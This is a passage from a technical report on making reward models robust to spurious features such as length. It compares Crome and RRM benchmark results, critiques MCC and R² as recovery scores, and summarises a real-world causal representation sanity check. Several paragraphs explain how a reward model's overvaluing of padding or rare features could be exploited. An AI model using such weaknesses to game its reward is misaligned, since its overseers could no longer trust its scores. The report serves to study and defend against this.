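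Neutral pairs avoid the risk that a rewrite meant to change only style will also damage the content, but they test style only on responses that don't address the question. Let m be 1 if a response addresses the question and 0 if it does not. The reward m(Q + L) scores both responses in every neutral pair equally, but it is as biased towards length as Q + L whenever the response is relevant. (This counterexample is original to this report.) The causal pairs would reveal this bias only if some of the improved answers were shorter than the originals.

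Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. With a 9-billion-parameter base model and Bradley-Terry training, their method, Crome, scored 85.5%, compared with 83.5% for RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method, and 79.1% for a plain reward model. Most of the gain over RRM came from safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%). Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

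Another benchmark, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant material without changing which response is better. When a smaller, openly available model wrote the rewrites and the reward model read both responses together, Crome scored 67.9%, RRM 64.7% and the plain model 60.0%. All three scored above 80% on the original RewardBench, so Crome reduces the sensitivity to wording but leaves much of it.

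The advantage also grew when the reward models had more responses to choose from. With four responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the plain model's in 14%. With 32 responses, those shares rose to 45% and 22%. A larger set is more likely to contain a response with some rare feature that a reward model overvalues.

Crome also has a theorem, but it is about estimating weights, not recovering latent factors. It takes the causal qualities as given, treats all features as binary, and assumes perfect rewrites. The estimation error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The theorem also assumes that the causal qualities do not influence the spurious features, but Srivastava and colleagues give an example that violates this assumption, in which clarity changes an answer's length.

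In practice, the language model's list decides what is non-spurious. If it includes thoroughness, Crome may teach the reward model to prefer longer answers.

### What R² and correlation scores measure

None of these text experiments checks whether a representation contains the true factors, because nobody knows those factors' values. Researchers can check this only with simulated data or a system whose factors they control, and they mostly use two scores to do so.

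The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between the true factors and the recovered coordinates, with each factor matched to a different coordinate so that the average is as high as possible. R² measures how well a regression predicts the true factors from the recovered coordinates.

Suppose Q and L are independent with equal variance, and a method recovers (Q − L)/√2 and (Q + L)/√2. Each coordinate has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71. R² is 1, because a regression can undo the mixing. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) points out that R² therefore cannot distinguish component-wise recovery from recovery up to a linear transformation. The two scores can differ widely in practice. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* reports an MCC of 0.36 and an R² of 0.92 for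 the same contrastive method.

R² suits a theorem about a block of factors, since such a theorem allows mixing within the block, but the direction of the regression matters. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulations, measures how well the recovered block predicts the true one and treats a score of 1 as perfect. If the true block is Q and the recovered block also contains length, L, the score is still 1. Predicting the recovered block from the true one would give a lower score, because Q does not predict L.

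CARD's R² of 0.83 averages both directions but still has several possible explanations. All the factors might be slightly noisy. Or, if there were six independent non-spurious factors, the method might have recovered five perfectly and replaced the sixth with a spurious one, which would give a score of 5/6 = 0.83 in both directions. A reward model would be safe to use in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

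A coordinate can have a high R² and still have a weakness that a language model could exploit. If quality Q and length L are independent with variance 1, the coordinate Q + 0.3L has an R² of 0.92 in both directions. Yet ten standard deviations of padding would raise it as much as three standard deviations of quality. R² barely reflects this because responses with that much padding are almost absent from the data used to calculate it.

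Correlated factors make both scores harder to interpret. For example, the coordinates Q + 0.5L and L + 0.5Q have an MCC of 0.89 when Q and L are uncorrelated and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although they are just as mixed. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the factors become more correlated.

R² can mislead because a representation can predict a factor without containing it. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.9, quality alone predicts length with an R² of 0.81. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that avoids this problem. It tests whether a recovered coordinate is still associated with a factor when the other true factors are held fixed, and counts how often the results differ from what the theory predicts. With quality held fixed, a coordinate equal to quality (Q) has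 no remaining association with length (L), but one equal to Q + 0.5L does.

Joshi and colleagues show that random coordinates, unrelated to any factor, have an MCC of roughly √(2 log m / n) for m coordinates and n examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 200 labelled texts, this is about 0.29. An analyst who searches a language model's internal representation for a coordinate that matches "quality" could therefore find a correlation of this size by chance.

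### Recovering known factors from a physical system

Most tests of causal representation learning use data simulated to fit the method's own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a real apparatus, a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The experimenters set all five, so they know the true values. A network trained on those values can recover them reliably from the images.

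The experiments tested each of three methods on data that met its assumptions about the factors, and also on images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

The first method compares data from different interventions on the factors. Its MCC was 0.89 on the simulated images but only 0.29 on the real ones, and it inferred very different causal structures each time it ran. The main difference between the two datasets is noise from the light source and the camera. This noise is not simply added to the image, although many theorems assume it is. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing.

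The second method, CITRIS, uses sequences labeled with the factor that the experimenters changed at each step. The average R² between each factor and its intended coordinates was 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data. Real-world noise can't explain this failure, since the simulated data had none.

The third method recovers the factors that two kinds of measurement share, up to an invertible transformation of those factors as a group. The surrogate theorem offers the same kind of guarantee. The method recovered the three colours from camera images paired with light sensors, even though different colour settings can produce similar sensor readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover a filter's angle from images paired with a sensor that measures the angle almost perfectly. The part of the model that processes images did not learn the angle, although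 a network with the same architecture learned it when trained on the true values.

Gamella and colleagues distinguish failures caused by wrong assumptions from failures of training. The first method's collapse on real images suggests that its assumptions were wrong. For the other two methods, the researchers tried many training settings and consulted some of the methods' developers, but could not rule out that the choice of network or too little data caused the failures.

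The experiment tests only how factors turn into observations, because the experimenters chose how the factors relate to each other. It did not include CARD or any other method for text. Gamella and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on more complex ones, but that success would not guarantee success elsewhere. A comparable test for reward models would need texts in which researchers had set quality, padding and agreement separately.
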